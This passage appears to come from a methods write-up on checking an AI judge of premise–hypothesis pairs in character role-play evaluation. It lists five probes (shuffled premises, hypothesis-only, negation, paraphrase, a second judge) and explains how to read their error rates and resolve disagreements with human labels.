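An experimenter can check for most of these faults before the main experiment. About 200 human-labelled pairs are enough to find serious problems, and all five probes would take roughly 1,000 judge calls, a small fraction of the number needed to build one average Fandom tree.

| Probe | What to do | What a good judge does | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled premises | Give each hypothesis a premise from another story | Answers neutral almost every time | Mismatched subjects, prior knowledge |
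| Hypothesis only | Replace the premise with an empty one | Answers neutral almost every time | Give-away words, prior knowledge |
| Negated hypothesis | Change "recruits" to "does not recruit" | Swaps entailed and contradicted, and keeps neutral | Reliance on "not", shared words |
| Paraphrase | Reword the hypothesis without changing its meaning | Keeps its verdict | Dependence on wording |
| Second judge | Use a model from another family | Agrees on most pairs | Shared misconceptions |

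An error rate of 5% measured on 200 pairs with shuffled premises has a margin of error of about three percentage points. Even a low rate can matter when most real pairs are neutral, as they are in rule testing. The experimenter should also report false contradictions and false entailments separately, because the former lower rule accuracy and the latter raise it.

A second version of this probe shuffles reference actions between scenes with the same character. Some of the shuffled pairs may be correctly judged entailed under the "character logic" prompt, since Haruhi is bossy in many scenes. The average score on the 100, 50 and 0 scale therefore shows how many points a model can get by being generally in character. If its predictions score 61 against the right references and 56 against shuffled ones, only five points depend on the scene.

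Negating a general rule requires care. "Haruhi may take charge" and "Haruhi may not take charge" can both be true, so the verdict need not change. The opposite of "Haruhi always takes charge" is that she sometimes doesn't, not that she never does. This probe is safer to use on single actions.

A language model that paraphrases a sentence may also change its meaning, so someone should read the paraphrases before using them. It helps to make two paraphrases of each sentence, one that keeps most of the premise's words and one that avoids them. If the judge accepts the first more often, copied words are influencing its verdicts.

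When the second judge disagrees with the first, neither should be assumed correct. People should label a random sample of the disagreements, and also some cases where the judges agree, because both could have made the same mistake. If the two judges rank the systems differently, the experimenter should report both rankings and use the human labels to decide between them.
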